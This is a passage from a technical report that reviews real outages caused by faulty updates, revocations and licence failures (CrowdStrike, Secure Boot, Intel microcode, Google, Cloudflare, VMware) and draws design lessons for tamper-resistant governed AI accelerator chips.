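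A server that doesn't answer an outside scan may still work inside the hospital, and the study did not measure harm to patients. It covered only organisations that use record software from one supplier, Epic, and its scans detected little of what ran in the cloud or behind firewalls. Some hospitals would also fall below the threshold by chance, about 2 per cent, or roughly 50, in any one scan if the counts followed a normal distribution. That is too few to explain the result, but the update could have disrupted somewhat fewer than 759 hospitals, or considerably more if many failures were invisible from outside.

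### The reforms and their record through 2026

CrowdStrike fixed the immediate fault in several places. On 25 July it added a check that stops the interpreter from reading past the end of the list and changed the sensor code to supply all 21 values. Its build tools now compare the number of fields in each template with the number of values the code provides. New tests use a real pattern in every field, and each new rule gets its own test before release. Any one of these changes would probably have prevented the crash. The company also hired two outside firms to review its code.

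Other changes would limit the damage from an unforeseen fault. Channel files now go through a staged rollout that starts with a canary group. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* describes a sensor that detects a crash loop and automatically switches the computer into safe mode. It also describes a toolkit for out-of-band recovery, meaning repair through a channel that works when the normal software does not. Customers can also delay channel files, and VentureBeat's *How CrowdStrike's 78-minute outage reshaped enterprise cybersecurity* reports that they can pin a particular version.

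*One year after the Crowdstrike disaster*, from heise online, points out that a customer who delays updates is safer from a bad one but goes longer without protection against new attacks. Waiting works partly because other customers install the update first and find the faults.

Microsoft has tried to spread the same practices to CrowdStrike's competitors. It discussed staged deployment with security companies at a summit in September 2024. CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors* reports that members of Microsoft's programme for such companies now commit to safer rollouts and to testing their incident response.

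Most of the evidence that CrowdStrike's reforms work comes from CrowdStrike, and there seems to be no published independent test of the self-recovery feature. Even a spotless record since 2024 would be fairly weak evidence, because the old process had also sent out several channel files a day since the product began without a failure on this scale until July 2024.

CrowdStrike has recovered commercially. Everything-PR's *Has CrowdStrike Recovered?* (2026) reports revenue growth of 26 per cent and a record $333 million in net new annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of subscriptions gained minus those lost. In June 2026 the US government closed its investigation into Delta Air Lines' prolonged disruption, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*, but Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike was still open in November. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses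 Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that United Airlines is in a dispute with its insurer, which argues that third parties have already compensated the airline in full.

The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* cites a figure of about $60 million for the credits CrowdStrike offered customers, around 1 per cent of Parametrix's loss estimate. A supplier that bears so little of the cost of an accident has less reason to spend money on preventing one. CrowdStrike's customers could at least threaten to leave, but the owner of a governed chip could not switch to a different rule-making authority, so the incentive to be careful would have to come from somewhere else, such as a liability rule in the law or treaty that sets up the system.

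### What carries over to accelerators

CrowdStrike put its interpreter in the kernel partly so that malware and malicious insiders could not turn it off. Microsoft describes this as a trade-off, because faults in the kernel are harder to contain and recover from. It recommends keeping the kernel part of a security product small and reading new content in an ordinary program that can crash safely. A guarantee processor could likewise read each new ruleset in an isolated process and keep the old ruleset if that process failed. This would protect against a ruleset that crashes the interpreter, but not against one that loads correctly and forbids something it should allow.

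The comparison with CrowdStrike is weaker in that second case. The Windows computers crashed rather than stopping to comply with a rule, and they often couldn't stay online long enough to receive the correction. A chip that stops work because of a mistyped limit might still have a healthy guarantee processor and a working update channel, so it could be back in service minutes after a corrected ruleset arrived. If the guarantee processor itself crashed every time it started, the chip would be in much the same position as a PC in a boot loop.

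The authority governing the chips would probably have more time to test updates than CrowdStrike did. CrowdStrike had to respond quickly to attackers, but a ruleset that lasts three months seldom needs to reach every chip within the hour. However, data-centre chips would be more exposed to a faulty update because they run day and night. Many Windows PCs escaped the outage because they were switched off during the 78 minutes when the faulty update was live.

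Hands-on repair might be easier to organise in data centres than in airports and hospitals, since the machines are in one place. If a technician needed 15 minutes per server, repairing the 1,250 servers at one site in the example fleet would take about 313 hours of work, or just over 31 hours for a team of ten. If each accelerator needed 15 minutes, the same team would have to work round the clock for more than ten days.

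These estimates assume that a technician can repair the chip. In July 2024, anyone with administrator rights and the BitLocker key could delete the bad file. The owner of a governed chip could not make a similar repair and would have to wait for the approvers to sign a correction. The guarantee processor would also have to be working well enough to accept it.

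## Boot revocations and processor updates that disabled working machines

A fault in the code that starts a computer can be harder to repair than a fault in Windows, because the tools that normally install corrections haven't loaded yet. Linux distributors, Microsoft and several hardware companies have released code at this level that disabled working machines. This code is more like the firmware of a guarantee processor than CrowdStrike's driver was. Some of the updates also made machines refuse software they had previously accepted, as an authority over governed chips would do.

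### How Secure Boot decides what may run

Secure Boot is a feature of UEFI, the standard firmware on modern PCs and servers. The firmware checks the signature on the boot loader before running it. The boot loader then checks the operating system's kernel, and the kernel checks any privileged code that loads later.

Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* describes who controls these checks. The hardware manufacturer typically owns the top key, called the Platform Key. Microsoft and PC makers each hold Key Enrollment Keys (KEKs) below it. Anyone with a KEK can change two databases in the firmware: DB, which lists the certificates whose signatures the firmware accepts, and DBX, the revocation list of what it must refuse. A single KEK holder can therefore stop machines from starting, whereas the flexHEG design would require k of n approvers to sign.

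Linux needs an extra step. Microsoft signs a small first-stage loader called shim for each Linux distributor, and shim uses the distributor's own certificate to check the next loader, usually a program called GRUB.

DBX can block a whole certificate or the hash of a single file. Blocking a certificate is often too crude, because one certificate may have signed a year's worth of boot software from many companies. Blocking hashes is precise, but every distributor builds its own copies of GRUB, and each build has a different hash. When researchers found a serious GRUB flaw called BootHole in 2020, the response added 3 certificates and 150 hashes to DBX. Debian's *SBAT.md*, a copy of the design document for a more compact scheme, reports that these entries took up 10 kB of the 32 kB that firmware typically has for revocations. With earlier entries, the list could reach almost 15 kB, which left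 room for only one more revocation as large as BootHole's.

The compact scheme, Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT), gives each boot component a generation number inside its signed file. Developers raise a component's number when they fix a serious security flaw in it. A firmware variable sets the lowest generation allowed for each component. If the minimum for GRUB rises from 3 to 4, shim refuses every GRUB of generation 3 or below, whoever built it, and the list does not grow.

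A distributor can also have a number for its own version of a component. If one company makes a mistake when it merges a fix, raising the minimum for that company's version blocks its faulty files without affecting other companies' files. Governed chips could also use a separate minimum for each chip model, so a wrong minimum would stop one model instead of the whole fleet.

Generation numbers are only supposed to go up. To retire a product whose support has ended, the SBAT document recommends raising its minimum generation number above the number in any file ever released for it. This deliberately creates the same situation as a licence that requires firmware version 52 when the newest version is 25, and the boot loader can't distinguish a deliberate retirement from a typing error.

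### The BootHole patches of July 2020

Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux widely used on servers, released its BootHole patches at the end of July 2020. In *Boot Hole Vulnerability*, Red Hat said that updating was the only way to mitigate the flaw, and recommended new GRUB packages for all customers. Customers who used Secure Boot also needed a new kernel and shim, among other packages.

At 05:15 UTC on 30 July, a customer reported that the updates made a fresh installation of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8.2 unbootable every time. The machine hung before the GRUB menu appeared. The public bug report, Red Hat's *RHSA-2020:3216 grub2 security update renders system unbootable*, soon filled with similar accounts from owners of HPE, Dell and Lenovo machines and from users of CentOS, a free rebuild of Red Hat's system.

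The new shim caused the failures, not the revocation list. It crashed on some machines, even with Secure Boot switched off. Users and engineers took most of a day to work this out. One user blamed GRUB at first, then tried old and new versions of it with and without shim, and found that both worked when the firmware loaded GRUB directly.

A Red Hat engineer posted a test version of shim about 13 hours after the first report, and users confirmed within two hours that it worked. The official packages came out on 1 August, about 57 hours after the first report, but the affected machines couldn't start far enough to download them. In *System hangs after POST and the grub menu never loads*, Red Hat told customers to start from an installation DVD in its troubleshooting mode, set up the network by hand, switch into the installed system and update shim.

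The early workaround was to go back to the previous packages, but on CentOS 8 the update tool reported that there was nothing older to install. Some people found the old packages on a download server and installed them by force. One administrator copied the old boot files from a machine he had not updated yet. A governed chip with rollback protection would reject this kind of repair.

The corrected shim had a fault too. On 4 August a user reported that it no longer read the list of extra keys that owners had approved, so a separately signed Nvidia graphics driver would not load with Secure Boot on. Red Hat opened a new bug report. An emergency correction to governed chips would also be rushed and get less testing than a routine release, which is a reason to send it to a few devices first, even while others are down.

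### The August 2024 update that was meant to skip dual-boot machines

In August 2024 Microsoft released a Windows update that raised the SBAT minimums to block old Linux boot loaders, which attackers could use to get around Secure Boot on Windows machines. Microsoft knew the change could stop Linux from starting on dual-boot machines, which have both systems installed. Microsoft (2024) said the update would not apply to those machines.

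On some dual-boot machines, Microsoft's detection missed what the company calls "some customized methods of dual-booting", and the update wrote the new minimums to the firmware. The next time the owner tried to start Linux, shim found that the installed GRUB was below the new minimum, blocked it and displayed a message that included the words "Something has gone seriously wrong".

Matthew Garrett, who wrote the first prototype of shim and blogs as mjg59, blames both Microsoft and several Linux distributors. He says Microsoft should have tested its detection more thoroughly, and the distributors had failed to ship a GRUB with a high enough generation number although the security flaws were already known. Shim worked as designed. The update was validly signed and contained the generation number Microsoft wanted, but it reached some machines that had no acceptable GRUB.

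While Microsoft was silent, owners found that they could turn off Secure Boot, or delete the SBAT minimums and keep some of Secure Boot's protection, according to Slashdot's *'Something Has Gone Seriously Wrong,' Dual-Boot Systems Warn After Microsoft Update* (2024). Microsoft left the SBAT setting out of its September update, so administrators of Windows-only machines who want the block now have to turn it on themselves.

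The owner of a governed chip couldn't make either of these repairs, but the mistake would be easier to avoid on a chip. Microsoft had to guess from inside Windows whether another operating system was present, but a guarantee processor can read its own firmware version. It could reject any licence that requires a newer version than it has and keep running under the old licence. The owner couldn't use this to avoid the requirement indefinitely, because the old licence would still expire, but the authority would have until then to correct a wrongly set minimum version.

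### BlackLotus and the cost of going slowly

Microsoft was far more cautious with its own boot manager. BlackLotus, a bootkit (malware that loads before the operating system), exploited a flaw in the Windows boot manager. Fixing the flaw permanently requires making firmware block the old boot managers, which Windows machines and their recovery discs everywhere depend on.

Microsoft originally planned to phase in its revocation of vulnerable Windows boot managers within a year. Schneier, in *Microsoft Secure Boot Bug*, quotes a 2023 report that a manual version of the fix would come out in May of that year, an easier one in July, and one that was on by default in the first quarter of 2024. The default version never came. In June 2024, Ogbuanya added a note to *Revoking vulnerable Windows boot managers* (2024) that the enforcement date was under evaluation. In August 2026, more than three years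 after the first patch, Microsoft still gave no date in *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) and promised at least six months' warning.

The fix adds a new 2023 certificate to DB, installs a boot manager signed with it, puts the old 2011 certificate on the revocation list, and finally stores a minimum version number for the boot manager. Microsoft interlocked the steps to enforce this order, because revoking the old certificate before installing the new boot manager would leave the machine unable to boot.

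An owner who keeps using Secure Boot can't undo the revocation, even by reformatting the disk. Old recovery drives also stop working, so an owner who hasn't made a new one may have no working repair tool. Microsoft therefore tells organisations to test the revocation on one device of each type before going further. It lists known problems with several types. Some HP machines need new firmware first, certain VMware virtual machines fail to boot afterwards, and Microsoft has blocked the revocation on computers with Qualcomm's Arm firmware.

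Microsoft's slow, opt-in rollout has probably kept many machines from being disabled, but anyone who has not opted in is still exposed to the flaw. Microsoft can accept that because an attacker needs administrator rights or physical access to exploit the flaw. A voluntary rollout would be harder for an authority over governed chips to accept, because the owner who most wanted to exploit a flaw in the enforcement firmware would be the last to install the fix.

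### The certificate expiry of 2026

The certificates that Microsoft issued for Secure Boot in 2011 expired in 2026. Notebookcheck, citing Dell, gives the dates as 24 June for Microsoft's KEK, 27 June for the certificate used to sign other companies' boot software, and 19 October for the one used to sign the Windows boot manager.

Machines kept starting after their Secure Boot certificates expired, because UEFI firmware deliberately ignores expiry dates when it checks a boot loader. An expired certificate therefore still works for everything already signed with it. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) had said in February that a computer without the new 2023 certificates would start normally and install most Windows updates, but would get no more fixes or revocations for the boot process. WindowsForum's *How to Check and Update Secure Boot Certificates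 in Windows* (2026) gave much the same account on 31 October, twelve days after the last expiry date. It is a how-to guide and doesn't count affected machines, but a mass failure would have been hard to miss by then.

The replacement Secure Boot certificates caused more trouble than the expired ones. In July, WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026) reported that Microsoft had paused their distribution to certain PCs because incompatible firmware could prevent those machines from starting. Clubic's *Microsoft reconnaît un problème avec les nouveaux certificats Secure Boot* (2026) also mentioned a risk of unexpected requests for BitLocker recovery keys. Owners had to wait for new firmware from the manufacturer, which may never come for some older machines, according to *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* (Collins, 2026).

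Microsoft could pause the update because nothing stopped working on the expiry date. If the firmware had enforced that date, Microsoft would have had to choose between sending an update that might disable some PCs and withholding it, which would certainly disable them. The authority responsible for a governed chip whose ruleset expires would face the same choice whenever a fault turned up in the next version shortly before the deadline, unless the approvers could extend the old version.

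### Intel's microcode, 2018 and 2024

Microcode is the layer of instructions inside a processor that controls how it carries out a program's instructions. The computer's firmware or operating system can load a newer version each time the machine starts. The processor loses that version when the power goes off, so a bad microcode update should be easy to reverse.

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit the way processors guess which instructions are coming next. Intel released microcode that gave operating systems more control over this guessing. On 11 January, Intel acknowledged that some computers with its Haswell and Broadwell processors were rebooting more often than normal after the update. It later found similar behaviour on several other generations of its processors. On 22 January, it advised computer makers, cloud companies and users to stop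 deploying the microcode. Microsoft then released a Windows update to switch off the defence that relied on the microcode, and Intel began issuing replacement microcode in February.

Random reboots are harder to catch in testing than a failure to start. Suppose a faulty update makes each accelerator crash once every 1,000 days on average. Testing one server with eight accelerators for a day would give a less than 1 per cent chance of detecting a crash. Testing 500 accelerators for a week would raise the chance to about 97 per cent, but operators would still have to distinguish the new crashes from ordinary ones. If the update reached the whole example fleet, it would cause 5,000 crashes a day, and a training run on 100,000 accelerators would lose about 100 of them daily. Microsoft's advice to test one device of each type helps find incompatible firmware, but it would do little to catch such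 infrequent crashes.

In Intel's second case, some 13th- and 14th-generation Core desktop processors suffered permanent damage and became unstable after months of use. In July 2024, the company said that a microcode algorithm had been requesting too much voltage. It later traced the instability to a clock circuit in the processor's cores that aged too fast under high voltage and heat. As the circuit aged, the core needed more voltage to run reliably, until the normal supply was too low and programs began to crash.

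Intel released microcode in August 2024 that capped the voltage the processors could request, and followed it with further updates. The updates slow or prevent the damage in healthy processors but can't repair those that have already degraded, so their owners needed replacements. Intel extended its warranty by two years.

Intel's 13th-generation processors went on sale in October 2022, 21 months before Intel announced the voltage fault. A canary group that ran the original microcode for a month would very likely have shown no problems. A ruleset that only permits or forbids work should not be able to wear out a chip, but firmware that sets voltages and clock speeds could, and the same update channel could carry such firmware.

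### Faults that wait for a date

In November 2019, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) warned customers that certain solid-state drives would fail after 32,768 hours of operation, or about three years and nine months. Neither the drive nor its data could be recovered afterwards. The only protection was to install new firmware before the drive reached that limit. The following March, HPE issued a similar warning about other drives that would fail at 40,000 hours.

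The firmware presumably counted hours in a signed 16-bit counter, which can hold values only up to 32,767, and failed when the counter overflowed at 32,768. Companies protect their data by keeping copies on several drives, but they often install those drives at the same time. HPE warned that drives put into service together would probably fail almost together. If they did, the copies would be lost along with the originals.

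AMD's second-generation EPYC server processors have a milder fault of this kind. A core can hang about 1,044 days after the last reset because it fails to wake from a deep sleep state. AMD advises restarting the server before then or turning off that sleep state, and said it didn't plan a fix. A server switched on at the processors' launch in August 2019 and never restarted would have run without trouble until about June 2022.

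A canary period finds a fault only if the fault appears during that period. For random crashes, testing more devices makes up for a shorter test, since 7,000 accelerators running for one day give as much exposure as 1,000 running for a week. This doesn't work for a fault that depends on a device's age, because even a million new drives tested for a month would all still have been 32,000 hours away from failure.

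Guarantee processors would be prone to such faults because they must measure time to know when a licence expires. Suppose the firmware counts milliseconds in a 32-bit number, which returns to zero after 49.7 days. If the firmware then treats a 90-day licence as expired, the chip locks more than a month early. A two-week canary test would end before the fault appeared. If a data centre had restarted all its chips together after installing the update, they would all lock on the same day.

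Engineers can look for counter faults by starting the counter close to its limit. On every machine, the Linux kernel sets one of its time counters to overflow five minutes after start-up, so that developers find the resulting bugs early. Testers of a guarantee processor could also set its counters forward, but they would need to know about every counter, including those in parts bought from other companies. HPE, for example, learned of its first drive fault from the drives' manufacturer.

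Failures in the oldest devices can also give a warning. If the example fleet went into service evenly over three years, one site at a time, a new site would start up about every two days. A fault at 32,768 hours would stop the oldest site first, then another roughly every two days. The authority would lose a few sites while it prepared a correction, but it could save most of the fleet. This only works if the fault depends on each chip's age, because a fault that depends on the calendar date or the time since a fleet-wide restart would stop every site at once.

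These incidents can't be used to estimate how often firmware updates fail, because people write up notable failures and there is no comparable record of the many updates that installed without trouble or caused a few unreported failures. The BootHole case is known in unusual detail because Red Hat's users worked through it on a public bug tracker. A similar failure inside one cloud company might never become public.

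| Case | Trigger | Detection | Reversible? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BootHole patches, 2020 | First restart with the new shim | Customer reports within about a day | Yes, with outside media | Start from a rescue disc and update or replace shim |
| SBAT update, 2024 | First attempt to start Linux | User reports within days | Yes, by the owner | Turn off Secure Boot or delete the minimums; install a newer GRUB |
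| BlackLotus revocation, from 2023 | Owner opts in on incompatible firmware or with old recovery media | Tests on each device type | Not while Secure Boot stays on | Updated recovery drive or a reset of the Secure Boot settings |
| New Secure Boot certificates, 2026 | Installation on incompatible firmware | Microsoft paused the rollout for affected PCs | Depends on the firmware | New firmware from the manufacturer |
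| Intel Spectre microcode, 2018 | Random, during normal use | Customer reports over about a week | Yes | Return to the older microcode, then install a corrected version |
| Intel desktop processors, 2024 | Months of high voltage and heat | Crash reports over many months | No | Replace the processor; new microcode protects healthy ones |
| HPE drives, 2019 | 32,768 hours of operation | Warning from the drives' manufacturer | No | New firmware before the deadline; afterwards, a new drive |
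| AMD EPYC processors | About 1,044 days since the last reset | AMD's published list of processor faults | Yes | Restart the server |

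## Outages caused by central permission and licence services

A working machine can still stop if it needs permission from another computer and receives no reply or an incorrect one. In a governed fleet, the licence service would be part of the control plane, which decides what is allowed, and the accelerators would be part of the data plane, which does the work.

The damage from a control-plane failure depends largely on how often the data plane needs its approval. If every request needs approval, work stops within seconds, but if approval is needed only to start a job, the jobs already running continue. Many flexHEG chips would have weeks left on their licences, so an hour's outage would not affect them.

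### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google Cloud customers rent computing power and storage, which they manage by sending requests to Google's programming interfaces. A program called Service Control checks each request against policies, including quotas that cap how much a customer can use. Each region has its own copy of Service Control and its own policy database, but one bad record stopped every copy, according to Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), which reproduces Google's incident report.

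On 29 May 2025, Google added code to Service Control for a new kind of quota check. It released the code region by region, but no policy used the new check yet, so the code never ran during the rollout and Google didn't discover that it couldn't handle missing values. Similarly, CrowdStrike's early rules never used the 21st field. Google's code also had no feature flag, a setting that lets engineers turn on a new feature for a few internal projects first.

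Two weeks later, at about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a quota update put a policy with blank fields into the database. Google copies this data to every region within seconds because quotas apply worldwide. Everywhere, the new code ran for the first time and crashed when it tried to read a missing value. Each time Service Control restarted, it read the same record and crashed again.

Google's engineers had built an off-switch for the new check, which they call a red button, and it worked. They found the cause within 10 minutes, had the switch ready after about 25 and had applied it everywhere within 40. The smaller regions began to recover first. In us-central1, one of the larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they shared. Engineers had to slow the restarts and send some traffic to other databases, and full recovery there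 took up to 2 hours 40 minutes. The last of the other regions was working at 12:48, well over an hour after the off-switch was in place, according to Google's preliminary statement, copied in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025).

BTW Media's *One policy, every region* reports that most of the machines customers were already renting kept running, but customers lost much of their ability to inspect, change or recover them. Google's status page also went down, so its first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began. An authority over governed chips would need to run its status page on machines that don't depend on its licences.

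### Google's login failure of December 2020

Google's outage of 14 December 2020 began with a mistake in October, when engineers were moving the User ID Service, which handles logins for every Google account, to a new quota system. They left parts of the old system in place, which wrongly reported the service's usage as zero. An automated system would have cut the service's storage allowance to match, but a grace period delayed the cut.

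When the grace period ended, the cut took effect and the account database could no longer save updates. SiliconANGLE's *Google blames last week's outage on Google User ID Service error* (2020) quotes Google's explanation that, for security reasons, the service rejects requests when it detects outdated data. Within minutes, people around the world couldn't log in to Gmail or YouTube.

The grace period had given Google weeks to find the mistake, but no alarm alerted anyone to it. Google had safety checks against unintended quota changes, but SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage* reports that they did not cover a service that appeared to have no load. A grace period on a chip's licence would likewise be wasted if the chip ran normally until the last day and nobody received a warning.

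The outage lasted 47 minutes. The timeline in GitLab's *2020-12-14 Google services are intermittently available* (2020) shows that Google turned off quota enforcement in one data centre at 12:22 UTC and in all of them by 12:27. Even with its services down worldwide, Google tried the repair in one place first, though for only about five minutes.

### Cloudflare's two outages in 2025

Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites. In 2025 it released new software in stages, first to its own employees, then to free customers and then to everyone else, with automatic reversal if something went wrong. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that configuration changes skipped these safeguards and reached 90 per cent of its servers within seconds. CrowdStrike had made the same distinction between code and data, and its outage came 16 months before Cloudflare's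 first.

Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure of 18 November to a change in database permissions. A query that built a file for detecting bots began to return duplicate rows, and the file grew from about 60 entries to more than 200. The program that handles web traffic had reserved memory for at most 200 entries, so it crashed. The query ran every five minutes on a database that engineers had only partly updated, so it produced good and bad files at random, and the network kept recovering and failing. This made the engineers suspect an attack. Main services returned at 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the trouble began, when Cloudflare sent out an older copy of the file.

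An earlier version of the traffic program kept running despite the oversized file but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Websites that used the score to block bots then blocked real people. A guarantee processor that kept running after an error could do similar harm if it filled in a missing value incorrectly.

On 5 December, Cloudflare's engineers were gradually rolling out protection against a newly disclosed security flaw. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so they turned the tool off through the global configuration system. Nobody had ever used that off-switch on a rule of this type, and it triggered a years-old bug. Cloudflare (2025) says the resulting outage lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28 per cent of its web traffic. Google had used an off-switch to recover from its outage in June, but Cloudflare's experience shows that using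 one can also cause an outage. If the authority over a governed fleet had a switch for disabling faulty rules, it would need to test the switch on every type of rule.

Cloudflare had promised safer configuration changes after November but hadn't finished them by December. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes another failure, in which a change accidentally withdrew some customers' internet routes. Cloudflare finished the promised work that spring. Its *Code Orange* describes staged configuration releases with automatic reversal, and a new rule for when a server can't read a file. The server keeps the last good version if it has one, and otherwise fails open or closed, as engineers have chosen in advance for that service. This is Cloudflare's own description, and the new arrangements have been in use for well under a year.

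### Restart surges

Fixing the original fault can cause an overload. After Cloudflare replaced the bad file in November, retries and a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed its customer dashboard from 14:40 to 15:30.

Google Cloud (2026) describes a power failure in London on 20 October 2026. One of the region's three zones lost power at about 07:00 local time. Customers' systems automatically moved their work to the other two zones and overloaded them, which spread errors across the region. Power returned to the data halls at 08:20, but engineers kept customers out while the storage devices recovered, and began letting traffic back gradually at 11:45. By 13:08, 99.5 per cent of the virtual machines were healthy. The power had been off for 80 minutes, and recovery took almost five hours more. Chips in lockdown would still have power, so their storage shouldn't need this kind of repair. However,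 they would all request licences and restart their jobs at the same time.

The usual protection against a surge of retries is randomised exponential backoff. A machine that gets no answer waits before retrying, doubles the wait after each failure and adds a random amount so that machines that failed together don't all retry at the same moment. Google found this protection missing from Service Control in June 2025.

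If every accelerator in the example fleet has lost its licence and requests a new one every ten seconds, the licence service gets 500,000 requests a second. If it can handle only 10,000, it is receiving fifty times its capacity and may well crash again. With backoff, the requests fall to 10,000 a second once the average wait has grown to 500 seconds. Some chips will then wait several minutes longer than necessary, but issuing 5 million licences at 10,000 a second takes more than eight minutes anyway.

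### Licences and certificates that ran out

In August 2008, some servers running VMware's ESX software could no longer start virtual machines, the simulated computers that let one server do the work of several. VMware had put an expiry date in test versions of ESX and forgotten to remove it from a release called Update 2. Redmond Channel Partner's *VMware's Updates Cause Problems, CEO Apologizes* (2008) quotes the chief executive's explanation that the licence expired when the server's clock reached midnight on 12 August. Customers in Australia reported the problem first because of their time zone. Virtual machines that were already running kept running, but customers couldn't move them between servers.

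VMware's *Current status on ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 issue* (2008) told customers they could set the server's clock back while engineers prepared a patch planned for the same day, although this could break databases and mail servers that relied on the correct time. Asked whether it could quickly open a licensing back door, VMware replied, "There is no licensing backdoor in our code." A governed chip with a secure clock would also rule out the clock workaround, because an owner who could turn back the clock could use an expired licence indefinitely.

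Ericsson's customers had no such workaround when a certificate expired at 04:30 on 6 December 2018 in software that mobile networks use to manage phones' connections. O2, a British network with 25 million direct customers, was disrupted for almost 23 hours, and Ericsson acknowledged problems in several countries in its *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018). Finding a fix took about 12 hours. O2 then restored service in phases to avoid overloading the network.

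Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, investigated and cleared O2. Its report *O2 network outage* (2019) found that Ericsson had hardcoded the certificate (written it into the program itself) and had never mentioned this to O2 as a risk. Ofcom considered O2's acceptance tests robust, but they were not designed to find a date hidden in a supplier's software. Data-centre owners would be in the same position with closed firmware on governed chips. Publishing a list of every expiry date in the system would be an inexpensive precaution.

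In August 2007, Microsoft's servers began to reject genuine copies of Windows. The servers ran Windows Genuine Advantage, a service that checked whether copies were legitimate, and someone at Microsoft had accidentally sent them unfinished code on a Friday afternoon. The system was supposed to fail open. Microsoft's *So what happened?* explains that a computer would have passed the check if the servers had been down, but they were running and returning the wrong result.

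Microsoft reversed the change within half an hour. This fixed the activation of new copies but not the checks on existing ones, and Microsoft lacked the monitoring to notice. The checks stayed broken for nearly 20 hours. Microsoft's *Update on Validation Issues* reports fewer than 12,000 affected systems. The penalties were mild, such as the loss of some visual effects and a message on the desktop.

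A reader commenting on Microsoft's explanation asked why the company hadn't disconnected the servers during the repair, so that every computer would pass. A licence service for chips could do the same if a refusal never cancelled a licence that was still valid. Engineers who saw the service wrongly refusing renewals could take it offline, and every chip would keep working until its current licence ran out.

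### Nvidia's GPU licences and its mining limiter

Nvidia already sells software that slows data-centre GPUs when they have no licence. Its virtual GPU software divides a physical GPU among several virtual machines. Each virtual machine borrows a licence from a server, which the customer can run on its own premises or use through Nvidia's cloud. According to Nvidia's licensing guide, a virtual machine that cannot get a licence runs at full speed for 20 minutes. The driver then limits graphics to 15 frames a second and slows other computation. After 24 hours, it lowers the limit to 3 frames a second and restricts the GPU further.

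A borrowed licence lasts a day by default, and the software tries to renew it long before it expires, so a licence server can usually fail for a few hours without slowing anyone down. Because the slowdown is gradual, administrators also get a warning while some capacity remains. No one seems to have published a count of how often licence faults have accidentally slowed paying customers.

Nvidia's licensing scheme is much weaker than the enforcement in the flexHEG proposals because it depends on driver software that the customer controls. Hobbyists have written imitation licence servers that the driver accepts. Nvidia can tolerate some of this because it loses only the price of a licence.

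Nvidia has also had a restriction fail open. In February 2021 it launched the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia wanted the cards to go to gamers, and said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and its firmware prevented anyone from removing the limiter. The following month, it released a test driver that accidentally included internal code for removing the limiter in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it, and the copies kept working with the cards already sold. Later versions of the card required a newer driver.

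Owners will complain within minutes if an update wrongly locks their chips, and they will help with the repair. But they may not complain at all if an update wrongly unlocks the chips, and those who like the result have a reason to refuse the correction. An authority that worries more about wrongly unlocking chips will tend to design them to fail closed, meaning that they lock when something goes wrong, which makes accidental shutdowns more likely.

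### Which safeguards an owner could exploit

After its June 2025 outage, Google promised to make Service Control fail open, so that requests go through when the policy check breaks. This is reasonable for Google because its customers can't normally break the check themselves. The same design would weaken enforcement on governed chips, because an owner who wanted to avoid the check could make it fail by unplugging the network cable.

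Randomised retry is safe by this standard, because an owner gains nothing from a chip that waits longer to ask for a licence.

Keeping the last good ruleset is nearly as safe, provided its original expiry date still applies. An owner might corrupt a stricter new ruleset to stay on the old one, but the corrupted file would fail its signature check. If a file has a valid signature and still won't load, the fault is probably the authority's, and the chip can reasonably go back to the previous version. The drawback is that new rules take effect later. In March 2020, a bulk update overloaded the cache servers behind Google's permission service, and Google Cloud (2020) reports that the service had out-of-date data for 14 hours. During such a period, permissions that an administrator has cancelled may still work.

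Owners can exploit a grace period, but only up to a known limit. If a 90-day licence has seven days' grace, an owner who expects to be refused renewal will treat it as a 97-day licence. The limit holds only if the chip records when the grace period began. A chip that allowed 20 minutes of unlicensed use after every restart could run almost continuously if its owner kept restarting it. Slowing the chip during the grace period would make exploiting it less attractive, and would give honest operators the warning that Google's engineers didn't get in 2020.

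Failing open is the most dangerous of these safeguards when it is built into the chip, but the authority could use a limited form of it in its own licence service. If a faulty policy record crashed the program that decides who may have a licence, the signing service could keep renewing every previously valid licence for a few days. No owner could trigger this by unplugging a data centre, although an attacker who broke into the authority's systems might. It would not help if the signing service went down too.

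## False tamper alarms and irreversible lockdown

If a licence service wrongly refuses a renewal, the authority can issue the licence an hour later. A false tamper alarm may be impossible to undo, because the alarm is meant to trigger permanent damage before an attacker can stop it. The evidence on how often this would happen is limited to security standards, manuals for devices that already work this way, and a few cases from other products.

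### How an enclosure detects an intruder

The usual barrier is a conductive mesh, a fine pattern of wire embedded in the enclosure's walls. A circuit continuously measures the mesh's electrical resistance or capacitance (its ability to store charge), and a drill that cuts or moves the wire changes the reading. Petrie and Aarne also describe measuring how radio waves behave inside the enclosure, although the prototype they cite has only been tested against metal probes.

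Other sensors are meant to detect attacks that don't breach the enclosure's walls. Very cold memory keeps its contents for a while after losing power, so an attacker might chill a device to stop it from erasing its keys. A brief change in supply voltage or a laser pulse can make a processor skip a security check. An enclosure may therefore monitor temperature and its rate of change, voltage, light and radiation. But heat, cold and unstable power also occur without an attack, and they can produce the same sensor readings as one.

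The sensors have to work while the server is off, so they usually need a battery. One alternative that doesn't is a physically unclonable function (PUF), which derives the chip's secret key from tiny irregularities in a component such as the mesh, so that damage to the mesh corrupts the key. Petrie and Aarne warn that generating the key might take seconds, while some attacks require a response within about a millisecond. A PUF could presumably also cause a false alarm if the mesh aged enough to change the key.

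### What the alarm can destroy

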